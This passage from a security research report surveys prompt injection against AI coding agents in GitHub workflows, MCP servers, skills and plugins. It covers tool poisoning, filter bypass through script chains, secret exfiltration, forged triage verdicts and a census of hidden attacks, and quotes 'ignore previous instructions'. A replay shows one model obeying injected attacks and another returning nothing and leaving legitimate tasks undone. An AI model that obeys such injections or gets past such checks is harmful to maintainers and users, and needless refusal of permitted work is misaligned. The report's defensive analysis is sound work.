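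The maintainers who didn't reply may have left the project, missed the message or decided that the risk was small. But public knowledge of a flaw doesn't guarantee a repair. Other people had already reported the remaining 153 of the 496 cases, and all were still unfixed when Wang and colleagues did their analysis.

### Cases that the scan misses

To estimate how many cases TaintAWI misses, Wang and colleagues checked 100 reports from each of the four other scanners, all on workflows that TaintAWI had not flagged, and found 13 real cases among the 400. Each of those scanners had raised between 750 and 2,000 such reports, with an unknown amount of overlap. If 13 in 400 is typical, TaintAWI missed very roughly 65 to 190 cases, and counting them would raise the overall rate from 3.7% to 4–5%. But the other scanners can't follow text through a model's answer, so this check could not reveal missed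 cases of the script-only kind.

TaintAWI also starts from the text that GitHub passes to a workflow with the triggering event. If the agent fetches an issue later, the analyser may find no path. This could explain why the study confirmed only 31 cases for run-gemini-cli, even though more than 100 workflows copied Google's scheduled example or a close variant. That example fetches issues with a command instead of receiving them from an event.

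Wang and colleagues recommend a similar design as safer, with the workflow passing only an issue's number and the agent retrieving the text with a restricted command. This keeps a stranger's words out of the maintainers' instructions, but the model still reads the text, and Daelman's test with Claude Code suggests that the attack can still work. A scan might therefore miss a project that follows this advice but is still vulnerable. It might also miss attacks through instruction files, the most effective route in GitInject, because the agent loads those files from the project folder.

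The study deliberately leaves out flaws inside the actions themselves, and researchers have found several:

- Microsoft (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Code action could expose a workflow's secrets when it processed untrusted content.
- GMO Flatt Security found that one mode of the same action didn't check whether a human had triggered it, which let an attacker bypass the restriction on outsiders.
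- Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* describes popular projects that let Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating dependencies, start Claude Code. An attacker can sometimes trigger the bot and so get past the check indirectly.

Some of the 335 workflows that TaintAWI counted as protected by their action's settings may therefore have been unprotected. Even if every guard in the study had failed, the paths TaintAWI found would amount to only 6.6% of workflows.

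At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee presented attacks on the vendors' own repositories. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged used default configurations, so the vendors couldn't blame careless users. In each product, one component marked something as safe, and a later component relied on that mark for a more dangerous purpose.

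Meged found three flaws in the Claude Code action, each after Anthropic had fixed the previous one. The first got past 23 checks on commands because the checks treated a Git option as harmless text, while Git treated it as the path of a program to run. After Anthropic removed the agent's access to the shell, Meged got secrets out through commands that only read files, and later through public download counters on Hugging Face. In Gemini CLI, Google had removed the secrets from the environment of the process that ran commands, but that process could still read them from its parent process. Google rated the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity and redesigned how the agent decides what to trust. The Codex workflow ran in two passes that shared a folder. An attacker could use the first pass to write an AGENTS.md file, which the second pass, with more rights, loaded as trusted instructions. OpenAI split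 the passes into separate jobs. The vendors have fixed all of these flaws.

Underhill (2026, *Black Hat 2026*) infers that organisations with similar automations could face comparable risks. That seems right, but tests on the vendors' own repositories can't show how many organisations face them. A scan of workflow files would also miss flaws in an agent's code, such as Gemini CLI's failure to hide secrets from the processes it starts. The number of exploitable deployments can therefore jump when someone discovers a flaw in a popular action and fall when the publisher fixes it, even if no project changes its settings.

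The collection of workflows is incomplete too. StepSecurity's *google-github-actions/run-gemini-cli* lists 956 open-source projects that use Google's action, whereas Wang and colleagues found 244 workflows. The counts may differ in date and method, and GitHub's code search limits how many results it returns. The missing workflows would bias the rate only if they were safer or riskier than the ones found, but 496 is well below the total number of vulnerable workflows on GitHub.

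### Private repositories

Wang and colleagues could search only public files, and their rate probably doesn't carry over to private repositories. A stranger normally can't open an issue in a private project, which removes the most common route in the study. Outside text may still get in, for example when an employee copies a customer's bug report into an issue. Private workflows may also have more valuable keys, and their maintainers may be less careful if they assume that everyone with access is trustworthy.

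An attacker may be able to get data out of a private repository without putting any text into it. Levi's *GitLost* describes a flaw that Noma Security found in GitHub Agentic Workflows, a GitHub product for building this kind of automation. Someone with no account in an organisation could post an issue in one of its public repositories, and the agent that read the issue would fetch data from its private ones. The safety of private code then depends on the security of every public workflow whose agent can read it.

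## Scans of add-on registries and marketplaces

Agentic workflows mostly rely on a few components from large vendors, but add-ons come from thousands of small publishers. Anyone can list a server in the official registry of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers in that registry in August 2026 and retrieved source code for 14,353 of them. About half had no stars on GitHub. Scans of these registries are probably the best available evidence about the smallest providers, although a few obscure servers may belong to large companies.

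### How add-ons put text into a model's context

A model's context is all the text it receives before it produces its next step. An MCP server supplies a name, a description and a list of parameters for each of its tools, and the agent uses these to decide which tool to call. The server's reply to each call also enters the context.

A skill is a folder containing a file called SKILL.md. An agent loads it in stages, as *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) explains. At startup the agent reads only a description of up to 1,024 characters. It loads the instructions when a task seems to match the description, and any other files and scripts when it needs them.

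A plugin bundles several such parts. In Claude Code, it can include skills, settings for MCP servers, and hooks, which *On the Maintenance and Co-evolution of Agent Plugins* (2026) describes as shell commands that run automatically at fixed points, for example after every file edit. Hooks run regardless of what the model decides, so a malicious plugin can do harm without prompt injection.

### Malicious, careless and honest add-ons

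A malicious publisher can write the attack into the add-on itself. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that in April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs hid instructions in a tool's description and got Claude Desktop and Cursor to send out data. Researchers call this tool poisoning. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a skill that posed as a stock-analysis tool. One line of its configuration sent every request, including any session tokens, through an attacker-controlled server.

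A careless publisher can leave a vulnerability for someone else to exploit. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, give the example of a server with one tool for writing files and another for running commands. The command tool refuses dangerous commands such as deletion, but it checks only the command line. An agent can therefore write a forbidden command into a script with the file tool and run the script with the command tool. The flaw does no harm until someone misuses the agent, which an attacker could do through a prompt injection in a web page or an issue.

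An add-on can also deliver an attack while working as intended. Invariant Labs demonstrated this in May 2025 with GitHub's official MCP server, Willison's example of an add-on that meets all three conditions for data theft. The attacker posted an issue in a public repository, and the repository's owner asked an agent to look at the open issues. The agent fetched the issue through the server, followed the instructions in it, and copied data from the owner's private repositories into a public pull request. The attack required no bug in the server's code, because the server is designed to return the text of issues.

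In *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of opening in 20 popular MCP servers, including GitHub's. They built controlled attacks where it was safe, and confirmed that 95 of 177 tools (54%) were open to indirect injection. Some of the other 82 may be open too, because the researchers left out tools they couldn't test ethically. But they counted a tool as vulnerable if it could pass hostile text to a model, whether or not a particular model would obey. All 20 servers read outside data, so 54% is not a rate for MCP servers in general.

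Twelve of the 20 servers came from the company that runs the service they connect to, so this weakness is not limited to amateur developers. Zhang and colleagues also read the source code of the 143 tools that their analyser had flagged. Of these, 132 passed on outside text without any filtering, and only six filtered it effectively. A tool for reading issues probably couldn't do much better, since legitimate issues are also full of instructions. When a tool passes on malicious text but isn't malicious itself, most of the protection has to come from the model and the harness.

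### Vulnerabilities in MCP servers

Kraishan's scanner searches code, settings and tool descriptions for 31 patterns that suggest a weakness. It reported a high-severity weakness in 11.1% of the 14,353 servers. To find out how many of these reports were real, Kraishan labelled a sample by hand, with 42 findings from each class of weakness, and multiplied each class's rate by the share that held up:

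| High-severity class | Servers flagged | Findings judged real | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server accepts connections without a login | 9.57% | 71% | 6.83% |
| Server forwards a user's credential to another service | 0.68% | 79% | 0.54% |
| Outside input can reach a command | 1.06% | 17% | 0.18% |
| Tool poisoning | 0% | – | – |

The corrected total is about 7.6%, but one person did all the labelling, so the correction is uncertain. Nearly all of the 7.6% consists of servers that accept connections from anyone. An attacker can exploit that without a language model, so the figure is nearly irrelevant as a measure of exposure to prompt injection.

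The scan's finding of no tool poisoning is more relevant. If a scan finds no cases among *n* servers, the 95% upper limit on prevalence by Kraishan's method is about 3.84/(*n* + 3.84), or 0.027% for 14,353 servers. But the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories, and with *n* = 4,238 the limit is about 0.09%. Pattern matching would also miss instructions in unusual wording. Even so, crude poisoning of the kind Invariant Labs demonstrated must be rare in the official registry.

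Zha and colleagues applied a more elaborate method to 10,121 servers collected between April and July 2025. They used a language model to locate the code behind each tool and generate ways an attacker could misuse one tool or a chain of several. They then discarded those that didn't fit the code, using conventional program analysis. This produced 27,123 reports. The researchers tried to reproduce all 150 reports for a random sample of 100 servers, using isolated machines, and succeeded with 124.

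The 83% confirmation rate in the sample is not a reliable estimate for all 27,123 reports, because the sample differs from the full collection. It averaged 1.5 reports per server, compared with 2.7 in the collection. Servers with at least 50 tools produced 31% of the tool-chain reports in the collection but none of those in the sample. A safer result is that nine of the 100 sampled servers had at least one confirmed chain, such as the one that writes a script and then runs it.

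The researchers also ran four other scanners on the same 100 servers:

| Scanner | Reports | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zha and colleagues' own | 150 | 124 | 83% |
| The same language model without the program analysis | 126 | 64 | 51% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| mcp-scanner (Cisco) | 2 | 0 | 0% |

Cisco's tool did so badly partly because, in the mode tested, it only checks whether a tool's code matches its description. None of the scanners found every flaw. AI-Infra-Guard found 43 confirmed flaws in single tools that the researchers' own scanner missed.

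Two larger scans give much lower rates. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) covered 39,884 repositories and found 67 servers with previously unknown vulnerabilities that received CVE numbers, or 0.17%. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) collected 67,057 servers from several registries and, according to Kraishan, identified 833 as vulnerable, or 1.2%.

Scans of source code can't cover servers whose code is private. Zhang and colleagues found that 16% of the servers then in the official registry offered only a remote address, with neither a package nor a link to source code. In *Exposed by Design* (2026), Padilla instead tested 414 running servers that were reachable over the internet in July 2026 and found 68 reportable vulnerabilities, so at most 16% of the servers had one. About 92% did not use OAuth, a standard way of logging in, though a server that only returns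 public information may not need it. In one three-day interval, 42% of the live servers disappeared. Some were probably brief experiments that nobody else used.

Kraishan's census also provides some evidence that the smallest publishers do worse. Before correction for false alarms, the scanner flagged a high-severity weakness in 7.5% of the most popular tenth of servers and 18.6% of the second-least popular tenth. The rates between those two groups show no clear pattern, and there is no overall correlation between stars and flagged weaknesses. However, popular servers tend to have more code, which gives the scanner more to flag. After Kraishan adjusted for the amount of code and its age, the odds of being flagged were about one-fifth as high for a server with 1,000 stars as for a comparable server with none. The model explains very little of the variation between servers.

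### Skills

Skills appeared in Claude Code in late 2025, and by March 2026 a study had counted 238,180 of them, according to *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026). Three academic scans examined large samples. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) crawled two marketplaces in December 2025 and searched 31,132 skills for vulnerability patterns, with help from a language model. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) processed 98,380 skills and used their behaviour to confirm which were malicious. *SkillsMetric* (2026) scored the risk of 138,133 skills from the text of SKILL.md, and its researchers read the highest-scoring ones.

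| Scan | Skills | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | At least one vulnerability pattern | 26.1% |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | Signs of likely malicious intent | About 5% |
| *SkillsMetric* | 138,133 | Risk score above a threshold | 1.75% |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | Confirmed malice (157 skills) | 0.16% |

The highest rate is more than 160 times the lowest. The studies counted different things, and timing explains little of the gap, because most of the 98,380 skills came from a marketplace that the December study had crawled about a month earlier. Skills that deploy software and skills that steal credentials both have to read credentials and contact a server. *Beyond Maliciousness* therefore separates what a skill can do from evidence of malicious intent. Users often can't check for either before installing a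 skill, because the skill format doesn't require authors to declare everything it may use.

False alarms matter a great deal when real malice is rare. The skills with the highest scores in *SkillsMetric* were mostly legitimate security tools, such as antivirus scanners. Suppose malice was as common in that collection as among the 98,380 skills. Then it would contain about 220 malicious skills. The scan flagged 2,414, so even if it had caught every malicious one, only about one flagged skill in eleven would have been malicious. (The scan didn't read the scripts that accompany skills, where malicious code is more likely to be, so it could also have missed many.)

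Confirmed counts are too low because they leave out whatever the first filter missed. *MalSkillBench* (2026) tested scanners on a mixture of real and generated malicious skills. One scanner caught 8.7% of the malicious skills and another caught 84%, but more than 40% of the second scanner's alerts were false. Marketplaces and skill authors also remove bad skills before researchers can count them. *Agent Skills in the Wild* dropped 7,353 entries, 17% of its initial crawl, because their repositories no longer existed.

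The choice of marketplace can matter even more. According to *SKILLLITE* (2026), Cisco reported in March 2026 that a single campaign, ClawHavoc, had planted more than 800 malicious skills in the public registry ClawHub, about 20% of everything there. Cisco sells security products, and the academic scans above give no comparable figure for ClawHub. But *MalSkillBench* collected 703 malicious skills from the same registry, so Cisco's number is at least plausible. It also found that these skills came from a few large campaigns, so hundreds of malicious skills may be the work of only a handful of attackers.

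*Context Matters* (2026) cites another analysis, which found a critical flaw in 13.4% of 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a second site. The paper says rates this high indicate either many malicious skills or many false alarms. ClawHub may well have had both in early 2026.

Many of the confirmed attacks are closer to ordinary malware than to prompt injection. Of the 82 hidden malicious skills in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, 34 were installers that downloaded and ran the attacker's program during setup. *MalSkillBench* likewise describes most of its real examples as familiar abuse of software packages in a new setting. A few attacks did target the model, for instance by rewriting the agent's identity and goals.

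### Review and pinning

According to *SkillProbe* (2026), the ClawHub registry compares new skills with known malware and uses a language model to help examine their code, but only after publication. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) warns that "rated clean" doesn't mean verified as harmless, because nobody has published how many dangerous skills the scanners miss.

A check also applies only to the version the reviewer saw. Of the 8,900 servers in Kraishan's census with more than one version, 41% had changed in meaning or destination while keeping the same identifiers. In most of these, only the description had changed, but 370 servers (4.2% of the 8,900) had moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan assumes most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry doesn't record tool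 definitions, so a publisher can change the text that a model reads without leaving a trace there.

The usual answer to this problem is pinning, in which the marketplace records the exact version its reviewers approved and the agent installs only that version. Pinning covers code and text inside the add-on, but not a remote MCP server that a plugin connects to, because the operator can change the server's replies without changing the plugin (Red Hat, 2026).

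### Plugin4Shell

In September 2026 the security company AIR showed that four large vendors' agents had not enforced their own pins. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* describes the flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. In the first three, the attack works like this:

1. A marketplace approves a plugin and pins it to a commit, an exact snapshot of the code. Git identifies each commit by a 40-character code called a hash.
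2. Someone who controls the plugin's repository creates a branch (a named line of development) and uses the approved hash as its name. They put different code in the branch and make it the repository's default.
3. The agent asks Git for the hash. Git finds both a commit and a branch that match, and picks the branch.
4. The agent installs the attacker's code and reports that it has installed the pinned version, because it never compares the two.

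Gemini CLI fetched the right commit, but a default branch with a different special name could then replace it. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that a single check after the download fixes this. The agent looks up which commit it has and stops if it isn't the pinned one.

Plugin4Shell is a supply-chain flaw, not a prompt injection, because no model has to read or follow instructions for it to work. The swapped plugin could contain hostile instructions, but it could equally run a program directly.

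The attacker must first control the plugin's repository, as a dishonest author, through a stolen account or by taking over an abandoned project. AIR had earlier reported that 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, were hijacked through their repositories. The branch trick also works only on hosting sites that accept branch names in the form of a hash. AIR says a marketplace could block it by allowing, in effect, only GitHub, though this wouldn't stop the Gemini CLI version.

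AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the agent can install the swapped code without the user doing anything. In Claude Code, automatic updates are on by default for most of Anthropic's official marketplaces and off for nearly all others, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), so people who use other marketplaces would probably have to start any installation or update themselves.

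AIR sells its own marketplace and advertises in the same post that its customers were unaffected, but the vendors' responses support its technical finding. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, released in June, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. Google told AIR in August that it would not fix Gemini CLI, which it is retiring. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) found no sign of a fix for Copilot as of 27 September, even though GitHub's documentation described pinned plugins as unaffected by branch changes. By 18 September none of the four vendors had published an advisory, and the flaw had no CVE number.

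A small company that chose a reviewed plugin and relied on the pin had followed the security model but was still exposed. The missing check was in the agent, so neither the company nor the plugin's publisher could repair the flaw, and the marketplace could repair it only partly. GitHub lets an organisation control which Copilot plugins its staff use, but this policy doesn't help if an approved plugin's repository changes owners.

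Depending on a large vendor also has an advantage. Once Anthropic and OpenAI added the check, everyone who updated the agent was protected, including users of plugins whose developers didn't know about the problem. Copilot users had no such update to install when Digital Matters checked, but they could limit who may add plugin sources and track which repositories their pins point to.

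## Counting injection attempts on GitHub and the web

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) of the security company Radware published what they believe is the first count of prompt injection attempts on a code-hosting site. They found 43 attacks on AI agents in 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments, or about one in 3.3 million. They counted only attacks in text that GitHub hides from human readers, so the real number is higher.

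### Finding text that only an agent sees

The material came from three places:

- Every public issue and pull request that anyone created on GitHub from June to September 2026, 95.1 million in all.
- About 47.6 million items from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, going back to August 2025. This was the only source of comments, and a thin one. In August 2026 it held roughly 2% of the issues that the researchers' own crawl found.
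- The README files of the two million most-starred repositories, plus 250,000 from repositories created in one week of October 2026.

In issues, pull requests and comments, the detector looked for HTML comments, which don't appear on the page but stay in the raw text that most agents receive. In READMEs, it also looked for invisible Unicode characters, text in the background colour and elements hidden by styling.

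| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| Scanned | 142,716,078 |
| Contain hidden text, not counting known bots and their markers | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by a fast language model | 34,448 |
| Kept by a stronger model | 13,141 |
| Not copied entirely from the project's own template | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by hand as addressed to an AI agent | 2,281 |

The template check removed 60% of what the stronger model had kept. Many projects put guidance for contributors in hidden comments in a template, which GitHub copies into every new issue or pull request. Without the check, one sentence in a template would be counted hundreds of times, each time as a different contributor's work.

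Nakibly and Babo then reviewed all 5,251 remaining items. They dropped 1,901 false positives and owners' tests of their own agents, 11 declared security tests, and 30 attacks on scripts with no AI involved. Another 1,028 were markers that only conventional software read or for which they found no reader.

The study counted text as an attack if it tried to make someone else's agent act against that person's interests, so a researcher's probe can count. Six of the 43 attacks sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack worked, but those services can also receive real secrets. Excluding these six would lower the rate to about one in 3.9 million.

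### Why keywords and classifiers overcount

A simpler method is to search for typical phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Nakibly and Babo searched one month of GitHub content for 3,721 phrases. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false positives. These included ordinary English (53), security reports or discussions that quoted an attack (29), and tests of filters (12).

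Language models did not solve the problem. The stronger model labelled 1,019 of the items that remained after the template check as attacks, but review confirmed only 32. Another 101 were projects' messages to their own agents, which are often worded as commands, and 830 weren't findings of any kind. The model gave the other 11 real attacks a milder label. Relying on its labels alone would have produced a count about 24 times the real number of attacks, while missing a quarter of the real ones.

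Manual review can't recover attacks that the models discarded earlier. GPT-5.6 Luna, the fast model that did the first screening, later followed some of the same attacks in a replay test. The researchers marked the hidden text as data and told the model not to follow it, but they would never have seen an attack that still made the model discard it.

### What the attackers wanted

| Goal | Attacks | Example |
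|---|---|---|
| Steal the agent's secrets | 19 | An issue told Gemini CLI's duplicate-finding agent to copy its GitHub token to a place where a later step might publish it |
| Use the agent for a side job | 16 | One account posted bait issues in 11 of its own repositories, telling any agent that worked on them to star all its projects |
| Forge the agent's verdict | 8 | A note in an issue for Microsoft's Agent Framework claimed that the issue had already passed review and told the triage agent to let it through |

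Of the 43 attacks, 39 were in issues and four in pull requests. The hidden text typically followed a plausible bug report or typo fix. In nine cases it named the agent's tools or output fields, so the attacker must have read the project's workflow file.

Nineteen attacks (44%) were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, GitHub, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic or Elastic, a search software company. Sixteen of these were in repositories belonging to the first five, which this report counts as large vendors. Without the 11 bait issues, which all came from one account, the six companies' share would be 59%.

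The other 13 attacks were in 11 repositories, mostly tiny ones. One repository held a small Discord chat bot, whose owner has a coding agent build features that users request. A user asked for a new command and added hidden text saying the command should secretly award them a million points. The user also suggested disguising the name in the code. The stakes were low, but the same trick could put a backdoor into more serious software.

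Among the 35 attacks whose author's account still existed, the median account was 2.8 years old at the time of the attack. Accounts that old could belong to security researchers and bounty hunters, or to criminals who stole them or prepared them long in advance, and the data isn't enough to distinguish these groups.

Nakibly and Babo found only two distinct attacks in READMEs, each also present in a renamed copy of the repository. One told language models to buy a particular digital token, and the other told coding agents to run a long installation and training sequence without asking the user. The 250,000 new repositories contained none, but that sample is too small to support the researchers' conclusion that attackers don't operate in obscure new repositories. At the rate found in popular repositories, four in two million, 250,000 repositories would contain an average of only 0.5 attacks.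 Finding none is compatible with a rate up to about six times that of the popular repositories.

Microsoft separately saw injection attempts in public repositories that used agents from several vendors. One attempt was in an HTML comment. In another, someone presented an attack as a feature request in a copy of a well-known documentation project, and the agent there added hostile code to a page. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the copy to test which attacks work. If the attacker owned the copy, the census would have excluded this attempt as an owner's self-test, so its total leaves out some preparation for attacks.

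When Nakibly and Babo checked again on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and intact. Seven of the eight deleted attacks were bait issues in repositories that the account's owner had removed. Only one attacked project, Microsoft's Wassette, had deleted the attack. Some maintainers had closed the issue, but closing an issue doesn't remove its text, so an agent that searches old issues for duplicates could still read it.

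### Hidden messages to a project's own agents

Only 2% of the 2,281 findings were attacks. Two thirds (1,519) came from projects coordinating their own agents, mostly through messages the agents leave for each other. In the aidevops project, for example, an agent claims an issue by posting a hidden message with its name and the time. It then waits eight seconds and rereads the thread, and whichever agent posted first gets the issue.

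Another 374 findings steered what an agent writes, including 43 in which someone only asked an AI reviewer to write in Japanese. The remaining 345 findings were defensive, such as a line in the OpenHands projects' template telling agents not to edit the section reserved for a human.

Coordination messages also account for most of the recent growth in findings. Between June and September, all findings rose from 7.0 to 15.4 per million new issues and pull requests, and coordination messages rose from 1.9 to 10.1. Attacks showed no clear trend, with monthly counts of 15, 5, 8 and 4. Of the 15 in June, 11 were the bait issues.

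These messages create a new risk because anyone who can comment in a public thread can type the same text. An agent that doesn't check who wrote a message might accept an outsider's forged claim or approval. The most tempting targets for forgery are 47 markers in 10 projects that record an approval, a change ready to merge or a skipped check. Nakibly and Babo didn't examine whether the software that reads these markers checks who wrote them, and they saw no attack that copied a real marker. A project can avoid the problem by accepting markers only from trusted accounts, or by using a visible label that only maintainers can set.

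Most projects that use such markers are small, with a median of one star per repository. If forgery becomes common, small experimental projects are therefore likely to be the most exposed.

### Replaying the attacks on five models

To see whether the attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo tested each one on five models. They set up each model as the kind of agent the attack targeted, with a short system prompt and four simulated tools for running commands, reading files, adding labels and posting comments. They recorded which tools the model tried to use but executed nothing. They also ran every item with the HTML comments removed, and counted an action as following the attack's instructions only if the model didn't take it in that second run.

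| Model | Obeyed (of 43) | Gave no answer | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |

Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, obeyed seven attacks fully and one partly. It followed four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict, but only four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. A false label probably looks more like normal triage work than a command that prints secret keys. Seven of Luna's eight failures came from the 17 attacks on triage agents, a failure rate of 41%, and high-volume jobs like triage tend to go to cheap models.

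OpenAI's August averages, in which Luna did slightly better than Terra, gave no indication of this result. With 43 attacks per model, a difference of eight to none is unlikely to be chance. A provider that chose Luna for triage because of its published average would have been misled about this job.

Opus avoided all the attacks, but in about half the runs it did so by returning nothing, which left the legitimate task undone. It also returned nothing in six runs without the hidden text, probably because of something in the visible text.

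The four models that scored zero may still be vulnerable. If the 43 attacks were a random sample of what attackers write, a model that resisted all of them could still obey up to about 7% of such attacks. Each model also gave only one response per attack, so the test didn't cover attacks that unfold over several steps. The researchers didn't test any Gemini models, although five of the attacks were in Google's repositories.

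### Removing hidden comments

None of the models followed an attack once the HTML comments were removed. This was almost certain in advance, because the detector had covered only HTML comments in issues and pull requests, so removing the comments removed the attacks. The result confirms that the visible parts of these posts were harmless. It can't show how well the filter would work against attackers who adapt to it, most easily by putting the attack in the visible text. Hiding the text mainly delays discovery, since a triage agent often reads a new issue before any maintainer does.

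GitHub removes HTML comments from issues and comments before passing them to its Copilot cloud agent. Only people with write access can start the agent, and GitHub never shows it comments from anyone else. In August 2025, Trail of Bits noted the removal of HTML comments in *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* and looked for other ways to hide text in GitHub's formatting.

The protection did not cover every Copilot product. Orca Security found that a hidden comment in an issue could reach Copilot in Codespaces, GitHub's online development environment. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that Microsoft had fixed the flaw.

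Smaller providers can get some of this filtering without building it. In December 2025, GitHub (2025) made its MCP server strip invisible characters, unsafe HTML and hidden parts of code blocks by default, so any tool that reads issues through that server receives filtered text. A tool that fetches issues another way has to do its own filtering.

But blanket removal would also delete the 98% of findings that weren't attacks, including the claims that stop two agents from doing the same work. Nakibly and Babo therefore recommend filtering hidden text by author, removing what outsiders wrote and keeping what the project's members and bots wrote. This is difficult because an outsider's pull request also contains hidden text from the project's template, which the filter would have to recognise and keep.

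GitHub's lockdown mode filters by author more strictly, hiding the whole post, including visible text, if the writer can't push code to the repository. The mode is optional in the MCP server, and GitHub's guide to agentic workflows lists issue triage among the cases where a project can safely turn it off. Triage is also the job that attackers in the census targeted most. Because triage means reading strangers' issues, it is hard to keep the mode on, but turning it off leaves these projects dependent on other controls. Nakibly and Babo suggest giving these agents no secrets and only the write access the task needs, and never relying on a model's verdict alone to pass a security check.

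### Injections on the open web

Coding agents also read web pages, where hidden instructions are about as common as on GitHub but have different purposes. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 snapshot by Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They used 3,963 phrases and validated the matches partly by hand, often labelling similar ones as a group. This left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about 10 injections per million addresses. (Nakibly and Babo quote 13 per million for this study, but that includes 3,312 injections from two other search services that the researchers had queried specifically for suspicious phrases.)

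Across all three sources, 58% of the injections were meant to disrupt whatever AI system read the page, for example by making it output random numbers. Many others told AI systems not to reuse the content, or were meant to expose bots by asking them to include a particular word. Only 13 of 15,387 were meant to steal data, and 157 contained commands meant to do damage, such as deleting a database. The main targets were programs that collect web content, and site owners had written most of the injected text.

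Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of these injections on 13 models that were asked to summarise the page. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). Small models given only the page's plain text followed it most often, in 8% of runs. Plain text lacks the markup that shows a passage was hidden, so a coding agent whose browsing tool converts pages to plain text may lose a useful warning. In six runs, the model identified the injection but still followed it. Altering a summary is much less dangerous than running a command, and the experiment didn't test whether an agent with tools would have acted on the text.

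Google also scanned Common Crawl, so its April 2026 results aren't fully independent. It searched for known phrases, used Gemini to classify the matches and then reviewed them by hand. Most of the injections it found were pranks, attempts to promote a business, guidance for AI summaries or requests for AI to stay away. The few attempts at theft or destruction were crude, and many looked like experiments.

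Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a handful of pages or many. Google expects attacks to grow because agents have become more capable, which makes them more valuable to hijack, and because attackers can use AI to automate their work. That seems plausible, but the GitHub data from June to September don't yet show an increase.

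Injection is far more common where the writer clearly stands to gain from it. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) detected hidden instructions in 2,030 of 196,682 real résumés.

| Where | What the researchers counted | Rate per million |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub issues, pull requests and comments | Attacks in hidden text | 0.3 |
| GitHub issues, pull requests and comments | All hidden text addressed to AI | 16 |
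| Web addresses | Injections of any purpose | 10 |
| Résumés | Hidden injections | About 10,000 |

The résumé detector was correct about 86% of the time, so the true rate is probably a little lower, but still tens of thousands of times the rate of attacks on GitHub. An applicant has one document, a clear reward and little fear of punishment, whereas most people who open a GitHub issue just want a bug fixed.

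### What the counts miss

The GitHub figures are all lower limits because the census left out attacks in visible text, private repositories, source code and commit messages. It also left out instruction files, the most effective attack route in GitInject's experiments. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) found AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active repositories and in 59.6% of the most-starred. Nearly all of these files are presumably legitimate, but nobody has counted how often outsiders try to add or change one.

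In issues and pull requests, the detector also ignored every hiding technique except HTML comments. Nakibly and Babo think it missed few injections as a result, because 105 of the 107 READMEs with a finding used HTML comments. But maintainers write READMEs and mostly have no reason to evade a filter. An attacker who knows that GitHub strips comments for some agents has good reason to use another technique.

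### Why a low rate is not a low risk

A rate of one attack in 3.3 million items can still be serious for a single project, because most of those items were probably in projects where no agent would have acted on them. For a project with an exposed agent, the number of attacks it receives matters more than the rate across GitHub. Gemini CLI's repository received four between March and August 2026. If each had the 19% chance of success measured for Luna in the replay, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 56%. This is only an illustration, because Google uses other models and safeguards, and similar attacks tend to succeed or fail together. Even one attack can cause harm, as when a single injected issue began the compromise of Cline's release process.

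The concentration on famous projects is also weak evidence about who is better protected. The census lists 17 attacks on triage agents, all in repositories of the six prominent companies. Those companies adopted automated triage early and in public, and several pay bounties for flaws, so they are natural places to try an attack. A small project may have escaped because its defences are good, because it runs no agent, or because no attacker has heard of it. Nobody has counted the small projects that run an exposed agent, so we can't compare attacks per exposed project between the two groups.

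Being unknown may not protect small projects for much longer. Wang and colleagues' search for exploitable workflows was largely automatic, so an attacker could run a similar search and post a tailored issue to every project it finds, with almost no effort per target.

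## Incidents in which injected instructions caused harm

The GitHub census counted attempted attacks but couldn't show whether any had worked on the real target. The best-documented success is the compromise of the coding agent Cline in February 2026. An injected issue title probably let an attacker steal the credentials Cline uses to publish its software, and someone then released an altered version. Two incidents in 2025 also involved hostile prompts, but the attackers broke in by other means.

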